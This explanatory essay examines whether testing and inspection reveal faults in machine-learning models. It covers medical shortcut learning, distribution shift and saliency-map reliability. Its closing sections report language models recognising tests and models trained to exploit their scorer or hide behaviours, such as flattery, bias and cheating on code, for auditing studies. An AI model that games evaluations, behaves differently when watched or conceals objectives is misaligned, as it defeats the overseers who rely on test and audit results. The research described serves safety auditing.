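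Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate of

β − 1/D

This growth rate can be estimated from early case counts, but β and D can't be estimated separately. Cases grow at a rate of 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But at the peak, 30% of the population is ill in the first version and under 5% in the second. The version a computer returns depends on where it happens to start its search.

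Neural networks have millions of adjustable numbers instead of two. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the computer's random choices. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was almost no help in predicting its score on the pixelated ones.

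The same thing happened with a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Ten versions, differing only in their random starting values at the last stage of training, varied more in performance on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Only 287 images came from that type of camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample didn't explain all of the extra variation. Versions of a dermatology model also differed in accuracy on one skin type, though the evidence was weaker.

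Readable models can also fail to carry over to new settings. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear formulas that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together in clusters, so each formula used a different variant to represent each cluster. The formulas did about equally well on British people, but a formula's accuracy on British people was a poor guide to its accuracy on non-British people (a rank correlation of 0.135). Anyone could read the weights, but picking a formula that would transfer would have required knowing which variants actually affect eye pressure.

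Evidence that one trained model is reliable doesn't automatically extend to the next model the same code produces, which makes it harder to carry a safety record across software updates. But some of the models that are equally accurate in the original setting do transfer well. A developer can train several, stress-test them and keep the best, perhaps without losing any of that accuracy. This doesn't require looking inside the models, but someone does have to choose the stress tests.

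### The eye clinics in Thailand

A model can predict well and still not help. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied how nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand used a Google system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness.

Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, and patients could wait ten weeks for one to read a photograph of their eyes. Google's AI system could produce a result in under ten minutes with more than 90% accuracy, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an April 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. But its designers had set it to reject unclear photographs. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Those patients then had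 to visit a specialist on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

An accuracy score leaves all of this out if it counts only the photographs that the system accepts. Suppose the system rejects the photographs of 200 patients in every 1,000 and gives a correct answer for 95% of the rest. Then 760 of the 1,000 patients get a correct answer, but a hospital that had read only the accuracy score might have expected 950.

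The system later performed well in Thailand, however. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the team changed its procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images before patients had to travel. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, against 84.8% for the specialists who checked its readings, with about the same rate of false alarms. The study excluded people whose eyes nobody could photograph, so its results may slightly overstate the system's accuracy. Google has since reported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. Nation Thailand's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* (2025) describes a plan to reach about a million people in Thailand over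 ten years.

Explaining the network's calculations would have done little to help the nurses, because the problems were the lighting, the internet connections and the referral rule. The researchers found these problems by going to the clinics and watching. The trials in real clinics that Alex John London demands would also have found them.

### How an average can favour the wrong model

External tests usually report one average, which can hide a model's reliance on a shortcut. Suppose hospital A compares two models. One uses a marker on the X-ray and is correct for 95% of patients, while the other uses anatomy and is correct for 85%, so the hospital picks the first.

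At hospital B, the marker still works for 80% of patients. It has no predictive value for the other 20%, so the marker model is right about only half of them. The anatomy model is right about 85% of patients everywhere.

| | Marker model | Anatomy model |
|---|---|---|
| 800 patients for whom the marker works | 40 | 120 |
| 200 patients for whom it doesn't | 100 | 30 |
| All 1,000 | 140 | 150 |

The marker model is correct for about 86% of patients and the anatomy model for about 85%. Anyone comparing averages would again choose the marker model, even though it is no better than chance for one patient in five. The marker model is more accurate on average unless the marker fails for more than about 22% of patients.

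The choice between the models based on R(f, U) depends on whether U contains only hospital B as a whole or also the 200 patients as a separate group. If U includes the group, R is 50% for the marker model and 15% for the anatomy model. As with the asthmatics, a tester can include the group only if they know about it.

### Accuracy on the line

Averages from new settings are still worth a lot. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, provide the best empirical support for trusting tested performance. They trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and compared each one's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy on data from somewhere else. On most datasets, the results fell close to a line:

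Φ⁻¹(accuracy elsewhere) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy at home) + b

Φ⁻¹ converts probabilities to standard deviations, as it does in randomised smoothing. If a is 1 and b is −0.5, a model with 90% accuracy in its original setting gets about 78% in a new one, and a model with 95% gets about 87%. Both lose accuracy, but the second remains more accurate.

The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models tested on a fresh set of photographs collected in the same way as the originals, and for 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Earlier studies had seen the same pattern on rebuilt versions of standard test sets. Older theory gave no reason to expect this pattern, because it set only loose limits on how far accuracy could change between settings.

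If the models that were most accurate in their original setting were always the most accurate in new ones, a hospital could choose the model with the best original record without asking how any of the candidates works. It would still have to measure how much accuracy the model loses in the new setting, because the loss varies from one change of setting to another.

The pattern did not hold on the study's only medical task, finding tumours in tissue slides. Hospitals stain and photograph slides differently. Among models that classified about 95% of slides correctly at the hospitals they were trained on, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Training on artificially distorted images narrowed this range but didn't eliminate it.

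The findings of Miller and colleagues and D'Amour and colleagues are compatible because the two groups compared different ranges of models. Across models with accuracies from 40% to 95%, a line relating accuracy in the original setting to accuracy in a new one can fit very well and still leave a few percentage points of scatter. D'Amour and colleagues compared only models with nearly identical scores in the original setting, so only the scatter remained. A hospital choosing among the best products on the market is also comparing models with similar scores.

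The marker model would also fit the pattern, since it is more accurate at both hospitals. Accuracy on the line concerns average performance, so a model can show it and still rely on a shortcut that harms a minority.

### Searching for the patients who lose out

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such minorities directly. Their method, OODSelect, works in four steps:

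1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on data from one setting and measure each one's accuracy there.
2. Run them all on data from a new setting and record which cases each model gets right.
3. Search for a group of new cases, of a chosen size, on which the models that did better at home do worse. The search gives each case a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights little by little to push the correlation down.
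4. Check the result on models that played no part in the search.

The table shows the largest groups for which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. It includes rank correlations because a few extreme models can't distort them much.

| Task in the new setting | Size of the group | Correlation, all cases | Correlation, group | Rank correlation, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
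| Toxic online comments | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Objects in photographs | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Animals on wildlife cameras | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

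In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The 75% is a rounded figure for the chest X-rays. Her claim is stronger than the table supports. A correlation of −0.46 means that models with better scores in the original setting tended to do worse on the group, with many exceptions. In two of the seven rows the rank correlation is positive, so models that scored better in the original setting mostly also did better on the group.

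Salaudeen and colleagues studied models that had learned from four collections of chest X-rays to say whether a patient had any abnormality, using new images from a fifth collection. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest. This result is solid. In a slightly smaller group, containing 70% of the images, the correlation was −0.83 and the rank correlation −0.87.

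Those patient groups only partly describe the cases that the search selected. One category of pleural condition made up 68% of the selected cases, compared with 61% of all the new images. The selected cases also differed in their mix of sexes and races and in the share of patients with medical devices in view. A hospital couldn't use differences this small to decide which patients need a second opinion.

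### Whether the search exaggerates

For almost any pair of models, there is some group of patients for whom the model that is more accurate overall does worse. Suppose one model is right about 950 patients in 1,000 and another is right about 900. If the first is wrong about 30 patients whom the second gets right, the first does worse on those 30. A search with access to the correct answers can always collect such cases into a group.

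Salaudeen and colleagues have good evidence that they found more than noise. Randomly chosen groups of more than a few dozen cases almost always kept a positive correlation. The cases that most models got wrong usually gave a correlation near zero, so the method wasn't just collecting hard cases. The negative correlation also appeared in models that the search had never used, though it was weaker when those models came from different families of network. Thousands of models evidently make some of the same mistakes, and make them more often as their scores in the original setting improve.

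But the check used new models on the same patients, so it doesn't show that a group found among this year's patients would help anyone recognise the affected patients next year. The search also looks for the largest group it can find, so its percentages are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of the share of patients a typical choice of model would harm.

A reversal can also arise, even without a shortcut, because hospitals follow different rules when they label X-rays. A model that has learned its home hospital's rules very precisely will disagree more often with the new hospital's labels on borderline images. The search would pick out those images, even though the model had learned nothing irrelevant and might not have harmed anyone. Salaudeen and colleagues showed that the share of patients labelled healthy was about the same inside and outside the group, which rules out the crudest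 version of this explanation but not subtler ones.

The average still matters. If models that do better on the original data do worse on most of the new X-rays but better on average, they must do much better on the rest. A hospital that picks the model with the best average will probably make fewer errors in total, but it won't know which patients those errors affect. One version of the paper says that accuracy on the line is "often" a product of averaging over different kinds of cases. The abstract in the conference proceedings says that it "can be", which seems about right.

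### Attempts at a cure

Researchers in a field called domain generalisation have tried for more than a decade to train models that perform well in settings absent from their training data. Most methods use data from several settings. Some look for features that predict the outcome equally well in all of them, and others train the model to maximise its performance in the setting where it performs worst.

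Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested nine algorithms on seven datasets under identical conditions. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error on all the data pooled together, did as well as any of the methods designed for new settings once the researchers had tuned it carefully. They also argued that a method is incomplete if it doesn't explain how to choose its tuning values, a gap they found in earlier work. Developers can't choose these values by checking results in the new setting, because they don't have data from it yet.

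One popular test uses photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Developers train on three styles and test on the fourth. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 85.5% for ordinary training. Ten older methods designed for shift score between 82.6% and 86.3%, and only two beat ordinary training, both by less than a percentage point. The method that trains for the worst setting, which sounds closest to minimising R(f, U), scores 84.4%. Its U contains only the settings in the training data, so there is no particular reason to expect it to do well in a new one.

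Later findings have been similar. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls ordinary training "hard to beat" and lists later studies that found the same. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *ODP-Bench* that no algorithm has significantly improved on ordinary training. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) starts from the 2020 result and examines the same question for models that combine several kinds of data.

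The tests may be part of the reason. Stanford HAI describes an analysis by Salaudeen and Koyejo, who argue that a dataset on which accuracy on the line holds can't be used to test whether a method resists shortcuts, because the shortcuts still work there. Ordinary training uses every correlation it can find, so it performs best on such a dataset. This is a good argument for building harder tests, but it doesn't establish how often real hospitals resemble them. Discarding every dataset on which ordinary training does well would also make us too pessimistic about how well performance carries over.

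More recent work tries to match the method to the shift. As a proof of concept, Jiang and Teney (2025), in *OOD-Chameleon*, trained a program to recommend an algorithm for a given dataset. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, developed a method that selects a model's inputs in each new setting based on how the inputs there are distributed. It outperformed fixed selections in simulations and two real applications, although the gains on census data were small.

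It is also hard to predict where a model will fail. Yu and colleagues used 1,444 models and 29 datasets to test ten methods that estimate accuracy in a new setting without knowing any of the true answers there. The methods worked well on artificial distortions such as blur but generally failed on natural shifts. Lee's shift detectors had the same weakness on the supply-chain orders, so for now a hospital has to collect outcomes from its own patients to find out how well a model works there.

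### Larger and more general models

Training on far more data raises accuracy in new settings. D'Amour and colleagues compared their ordinary image classifier with a larger one first trained on a much bigger collection of photographs. Average accuracy rose from 19.7% to 55.5% on pixelated images and from 9.1% to 46.2% on images with very low contrast.

However, the arbitrary differences between copies remained. On the low-contrast images, the standard deviation between copies was 1.9 points for the larger model and 0.8 for the smaller one. Miller and colleagues also got mixed results from models first trained on a broad set of photographs. On wildlife images, these models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, but on satellite images they followed the same one.

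Salaudeen and colleagues tested general vision-language models without training them on any of the tasks. On the groups that OODSelect had found, the correlations did not reverse, ranging from 0.62 to nearly 1. The researchers warn against taking this as evidence that general models avoid the shortcuts. These models were never trained specifically on the home hospital's images, so they had less opportunity to learn its particular shortcuts. Their training data may also have included both sets of images, since many of the datasets are public.

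General models can also rely on shortcuts. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu and colleagues stress-tested leading models of the time, including GPT-5, on medical questions that come with images. The models often answered correctly after the researchers removed the image, and they changed their answers when the wording changed trivially. A correct answer without the image must come from the text, general knowledge or a lucky guess, so a high score on such questions is weak evidence that a model can read scans. Several stronger generations have appeared since and may well do better, but showing this would take the same kind of test, because a higher score on the original questions could come from better guessing instead of better reading of images.

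### What full robustness would require

In theory, predicting an outcome only from its direct causes protects a model against any shift. If a disease kills through low blood oxygen, the link between oxygen and death should hold at every hospital, even if the X-ray markers differ. Zuo and Wang restate a theorem that makes this precise. If U contains every shift that doesn't change how the outcome is produced, the model based on all the direct causes has the lowest possible worst-case error.

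In practice such models often lose to ordinary training, and Zuo and Wang explain one reason. Usually nobody has recorded all the causes. In a simple case that they simulate, an outcome Y depends on a recorded cause C and an unrecorded cause H. A third measurement X, such as a lab result, doesn't affect Y but carries information about H:

Y = H + C + noise
X = H − C + noise

Suppose each cause and each noise term has a variance of 1. A model trained on undisturbed data has a mean squared error of 2 if it uses C alone and 1.5 if it also uses X. If the model moves to a hospital where H is 2 units higher on average because patients are sicker, the error is 6 without X and 2.5 with it. If H stays the same but the new hospital's laboratory adds extra noise of variance v to X, the error with X becomes 1.5 + v/4, which is worse than ignoring X once v exceeds 2. Using X can therefore reduce or increase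 the error in a new setting, depending on what changes.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt asked what must be true of a system that already copes with a wide range of changes. In their setting, a system observes some facts, makes a decision and receives a score. An intervention changes how a variable behaves, for example by fixing its value. Regret is the gap between the system's expected score and the best score possible under that intervention.

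They proved that if the regret is zero under all interventions in a broad class, the system's decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the score. A causal model here is a diagram showing which variables directly affect which, together with the probabilities involved. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error shrinks roughly in proportion to the regret.

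The proof is a little like learning someone's beliefs by offering them bets. An observer who knows how decisions are scored mixes two interventions in varying proportions and notes the proportion at which the system switches from one decision to another. At that point the two decisions must have equal expected scores, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. With enough interventions, the observer can solve for all of them.

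The theorem depends on some strong conditions:

- The decision can affect the score but not the other variables that the score depends on. A weather forecast meets this condition, but a choice of treatment doesn't.
- No single decision rule is best under every intervention. Otherwise the system could follow that one rule and know nothing else.
- The system gets to know which intervention has taken place and can adapt to it. A hospital model with fixed parameters usually receives no such information.
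- The result holds for "almost all" environments, which leaves out special cases where separate effects happen to cancel exactly.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the result to decisions that affect the environment, such as treatments. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Everitt and two colleagues, 2025) replaces interventions with goals. It shows that a system which reliably achieves many different goals, each requiring a long series of steps, must have learned to predict the results of its own actions. The proof assumes that the system can observe the whole state of its environment, which is impossible in a hospital. It also doesn't show that a system which looks only one step ahead must have learned to make these predictions.

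A medical model can be useful without containing a causal model. The interventions in the original theorem go far beyond a change of scanner or an older set of patients. For a modest U, a model can do well with correlations that happen to be stable, and Zuo and Wang's example shows that using them can be the better choice. The theorem matters more when somebody claims that a model will cope with nearly any change, because such a model would have to capture how the outcome comes about. A developer generally can't work that out from records of existing practice alone, because different causal models can fit the same records. The developer would also need experiments, data from varied settings or prior knowledge of the causes.

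A model that captured the causal knowledge still might not be readable. The theorem covers what an observer could work out from a system's decisions under a very large number of interventions, but not where the system stores that knowledge. In a neural network, it could be spread over millions of parameters, with no part that corresponds to "asthma" or "intensive care". Someone who thinks robust performance can substitute for explanation can therefore accept the theorem and still argue that users don't need the causal knowledge that the model must have.

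## Whether inspecting a model finds faults that testing misses

A neural network can rely on a shortcut without having any single part that a person could label "hospital marker". Developers and auditors therefore use tools that turn the network's internal numbers into a picture or a list to find out what it relies on. The pneumonia team found the asthma rule without such tools because one of its models consisted of readable rules. For black boxes, the value of inspection depends largely on whether the tools show what the model really does and can reveal faults that nobody has thought to test for.

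### How heat maps and attribution scores work

An image classifier gives each possible answer a score and returns the answer with the highest score. The simplest heat map shows, for each pixel, how much that score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. This rate of change is the gradient, and a computer can calculate it for every pixel at once by working backwards through the network. For a formula such as 3 × age + 2 × pulse, the gradient is always the weights, 3 and 2, but in a neural network it differs from one image to the next.

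Raw gradient maps are noisy, so researchers have invented variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly altered copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up each pixel's gradients at steps between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies the total by the pixel's value. Guided backpropagation drops negative values as it works backwards through the network. Grad-CAM measures the gradient at a late layer, which gives a coarser map.

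SHAP, the tool that Lee used on the supply-chain models, divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. The score for input j is

Φ_j = Σ_J [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J and j) − v(J) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, and J runs through every set of inputs that leaves out j. The term v(J) is the model's average prediction when the inputs in J keep this patient's values and the others vary as they do in the data. The fraction makes the score an average over all possible orders of fixing the inputs.

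Suppose the average predicted risk is 10%. Fixing only the patient's age raises it to 18%, fixing only her blood pressure raises it to 12%, and fixing both raises it to 30%. Age adds 8 points if it is fixed first and 18 if it is fixed second, so its score is the average, 13. Blood pressure's score is 7. The scores add up to the full 20 points, but they don't show that half of the rise comes from the combination.

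### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

A heat map can look convincing without revealing anything about the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, from the top layer down. This erases what the network learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers destroyed parts of the network, but guided backpropagation produced almost the same picture however much they destroyed. Integrated gradients fell in between. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had been destroyed, but the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer matched the original map at all. The outline probably survives because the method multiplies the gradients by the pixel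 values, which leaves the photograph itself visible in the map.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in pictures of handwritten digits, as if the network had learned to recognise it. An edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a trained model, also produced pictures much like some of the heat maps.

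*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) partly defends the methods that failed, finding that the results of the random-weights test depend on the task and the images. The researchers made images containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label, so they knew which object a good map should highlight. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test. The 2018 results therefore don't justify rejecting a method for every use. But passing shows only that the map depends on the model, and a developer looking for a shortcut the model has learned needs much more evidence than that.

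### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in training data to test whether explanations would reveal them. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knees and identify dog breeds. In some training sets, every image with a particular label also had a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as defective if adding that feature to other images switched its answer to that label more than 85% of the time, and as sound only if this happened less than 10% of the time.

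When the researchers knew about the tag and ran the methods on tagged images, the heat maps from defective networks highlighted the tag, but those from networks without the defect often did too. The table shows how similar plain gradient maps of tagged images were to a map that marks only the tag. A score of 1 means the maps are identical, and scores below about 0.4 mean they are weakly similar.

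| Task | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

On the dog photographs, the map highlighted the tag slightly more strongly when the network was not using it, so seeing the tag highlighted would have given a developer no grounds to conclude that the network used it.

An engineer who doesn't suspect a hospital tag may only look at images without one. On untagged hand X-rays, gradient maps from sound and defective networks were only weakly similar (0.37), so the defect had changed the maps. But an engineer normally has no sound network for comparison, and nothing in those maps would suggest a tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

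The researchers also tried a method that measures how sensitive a network is to a concept the user supplies, such as stripes. It detected the tag and the stripes when they supplied those concepts, with fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but again missed the blur. When they supplied only medically relevant concepts, the results for sound and defective networks were similar. In a study with 200 participants, they warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. The unwarned group did not clearly reject defective networks with any of the explanation methods tested, and the warned group clearly rejected them only with the concept method.

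*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favorable conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all kinds of explainer at this task and argues that some may detect unknown shortcuts. This is compatible with a weaker conclusion from the planted tags, that a heat map supplies a hypothesis to test, as it did for DeGrave and colleagues' chest X-rays.

### What a single explanation can rule out

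There is also a mathematical reason to be careful with explanations of single predictions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a person learns from an explanation beyond the prediction. They first narrow the models the person considers possible to those that give the same prediction for the case, and then to those that would also receive the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the models left after the second step can behave in fewer ways on other cases than those left after the first.

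By this definition, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any smooth function. Suppose a lender tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that her score rises with income. The score could still take any value at £30,100. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP scores if the model could be a decision tree of any size. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, as long as the number is finite.

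The same explanations become informative if the person knows that the model is simple or changes slowly. Knowing a limit on a decision tree's depth is enough to make SHAP informative, and knowing limits on a function's slope and curvature is enough for gradients. Some robustness certificates rely on such limits, so a guarantee about a model's stability can make an explanation of it more useful.

These proofs concern what an explanation rules out for certain. Trained models aren't arbitrary functions, and an explanation that rules out nothing for certain can still suggest where to look for faults. Günther and colleagues accept that the problem may not matter much for a developer who is debugging code. It matters more if a company offers the explanation as proof that its model is sound.

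Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose two consistency checks for explanations when no correct answer is known. First, a method should give similar explanations for similar cases and models, and different explanations for different ones. Guided backpropagation failed this check when it produced the same map for a trained network and a random one. Second, methods with the same goal should agree with each other, which LIME and SHAP often don't.

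Explanation methods can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a weakness. In the dog-breed experiment, all four heat-map methods pointed to the tag even though the network ignored it. The first check could expose this error, but only if the auditor has a second network that works differently. Deciding which models are similar is also hard. D'Amour's copies had nearly identical test scores but different faults, so a good method might have to explain them differently. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that their study is conceptual and that nobody yet knows how well passing both checks predicts a correct explanation.

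### Finding a shortcut and removing it

Explanations might be more useful for repairing a model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares five ways of correcting a network that relies on a shortcut. Three use explanations to locate the shortcut or to create new training images. The other two don't use explanations. One of these two, Group DRO, gives extra weight to whichever group of images the network handles worst.

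Four of the five image collections had 800 training images and 200 validation images, which were used to choose settings and versions. In the harder variant of each, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of images. For example, nearly all smiling faces had a bold watermark and nearly all unsmiling faces had a faint one. In the fifth collection, of ovarian follicles, the shortcut arose naturally because mature follicles tend to be larger.

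The table shows ordinary accuracy on the validation images, then accuracy on new images averaged over four groups (each label with and without the shortcut feature). CFKD is the explanation-based method that did best most often.

| Task and shortcut | Validation accuracy before repair | Group average before repair | After Group DRO | After CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | 97.5% | 51.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
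| Smiling; watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 56.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| Tumour slides; hospital's colour tint | 99.0% | 55.3% | 72.6% | 78.7% |
| Follicle maturity; size | 89.3% | 72.5% | 79.2% | 83.9% |

The tumour network's accuracy was 9.2% in the worst of the four groups, but a developer who looked only at the validation score would have thought the network almost perfect.

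CFKD alters an image until the network's answer flips, then asks an expert whether the correct answer has changed too. If only the watermark has changed, the altered image goes into the training set with its original label. An advantage of this method is that nobody has to name the shortcut in advance. But in the experiment the "expert" was another network, trained on data without the shortcut, and a hospital might need hundreds of such judgements, which could be expensive. CFKD also gained nothing on an easier version of the tumour task, where Group DRO raised the average from 75.4% to 81.0%.

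The comparison may favour the explanation-based methods somewhat. Bender helped to invent CFKD, and the study didn't give the other method without explanations the separate set of images it normally uses for the repair. Delzer and Bender say this probably made that method less effective.

Every method except CFKD needs information on which images contain the shortcut feature. To find these images automatically, the researchers tried SpRAy, a tool that sorts heat maps into groups, each meant to reflect a different way of reaching the answer. It worked almost perfectly for the squares but produced no usable groups for blond hair. Among the unsmiling faces, only 6 of the 30 images it put in the bold-watermark group belonged there.

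SpRAy sometimes grouped images by features the researchers hadn't planned, such as a black bar across some tumour slides. The bar appeared only on slides with one of the labels, so SpRAy may have found a second shortcut. But the researchers usually had to draw the clusters by hand, knowing what they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could have obtained the same results.

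The smallest groups caused problems at every stage. In the constructed collections, a minority group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. Accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one lucky answer raises the average over four groups by 12.5 points. Developers who use that average to choose between repairs are choosing largely by chance. In one case, a correction at the network's first layer scored best on the validation images, but a correction at the sixth worked best on new images. A clinic with two patients of a certain kind has the same problem, and inspecting the model doesn't provide more data on such patients.

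### When a model can recognise a test

Testing assumes that a model's behaviour in the test is a fair sample of its behaviour in use. This is usually reasonable for a mammography program, which receives the same kind of scan in a trial as in ordinary use. But a language model receives a written description of a situation, and the wording may reveal that the situation is artificial. If the model responds differently to situations that look like tests, a good test result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

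By the 3/n rule, 30,000 independent test cases without a failure normally suggest a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If the model recognises nine in ten of those cases as tests and always behaves well in them, only the other 3,000 bear on its behaviour elsewhere, and they support a limit of only 1 in 1,000. Testers generally don't know what share the model recognises. Adding more varied tests to U helps only if the model can't distinguish some of them from real use.

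Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the company's safety tests of the model, reported that the model sometimes remarked that it was being tested. Inspection may help show whether recognising a test affects the model's behaviour, because researchers can look for internal activity associated with that recognition, change it, and see whether the behaviour changes. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work of this kind on Claude Sonnet, in which simply adding to or subtracting from the internal activity worked better than more complex methods.

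### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a fault that a language model didn't readily reveal. They trained the model to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

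Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that some of the successful teams made productive use of interpretability tools. The exercise is good evidence that access matters, but the successful teams had the training data as well as the internals, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas an auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know this and has to worry about false alarms.

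A larger experiment, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), better distinguishes the effects of different tools. The researchers built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests in policy discussions. Instead of human teams, an AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 set-ups, for more than 11,000 runs in all. The agent could always converse with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

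The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone. The three best tools, which have a second AI model write many varied prompts, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They are black-box tools, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. Tools that examine or alter the model's internals did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 4 points on the hardest ones. One tool, meant to make the model more honest, cut overall success to 22.3% because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have.

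Inspection did find some things that conversation missed. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs by talking to it. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent discovered it in 8. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, many of which people can label. Some of the active features concerned regulation and criticism of government. But two of the black-box tools led to success in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

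The agent failed partly because it used the evidence poorly. Another model cheated on programming tasks, and the sparse autoencoder showed features about programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for cheating. A more capable investigator might have made the connection, so the experiment probably understates what the internal tools can do. But researchers had deliberately trained each behaviour into the models through narrow training, which may make it easier to find than a fault that emerges by itself. Success on the hardest group of models averaged 22.2% across all the tools, so some hidden behaviours can escape both testing and inspection.

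### The 2025 dispute over mechanistic interpretability

In April 2025, Amodei argued that AI companies should put much more effort into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how models work internally. A model's outward behaviour is poor evidence of whether it may deceive people, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. Amodei wants something like an MRI scan for models that would reveal a wide range of problems, including ones nobody had thought to test for.

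Amodei is optimistic because of recent progress. Researchers had traced how a model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help to activate Austin. Researchers could also change a model's behaviour by strengthening a feature, which led one version of Claude to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei bet that a reliable scan would exist within 5 to 10 years, and set Anthropic a goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

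According to the essay, Anthropic had found about 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small one might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, researchers had found at most about 3% of the concepts in the medium-sized model. Finding a worrying feature would still be informative, but a search that found none would be very weak evidence that the model had none.

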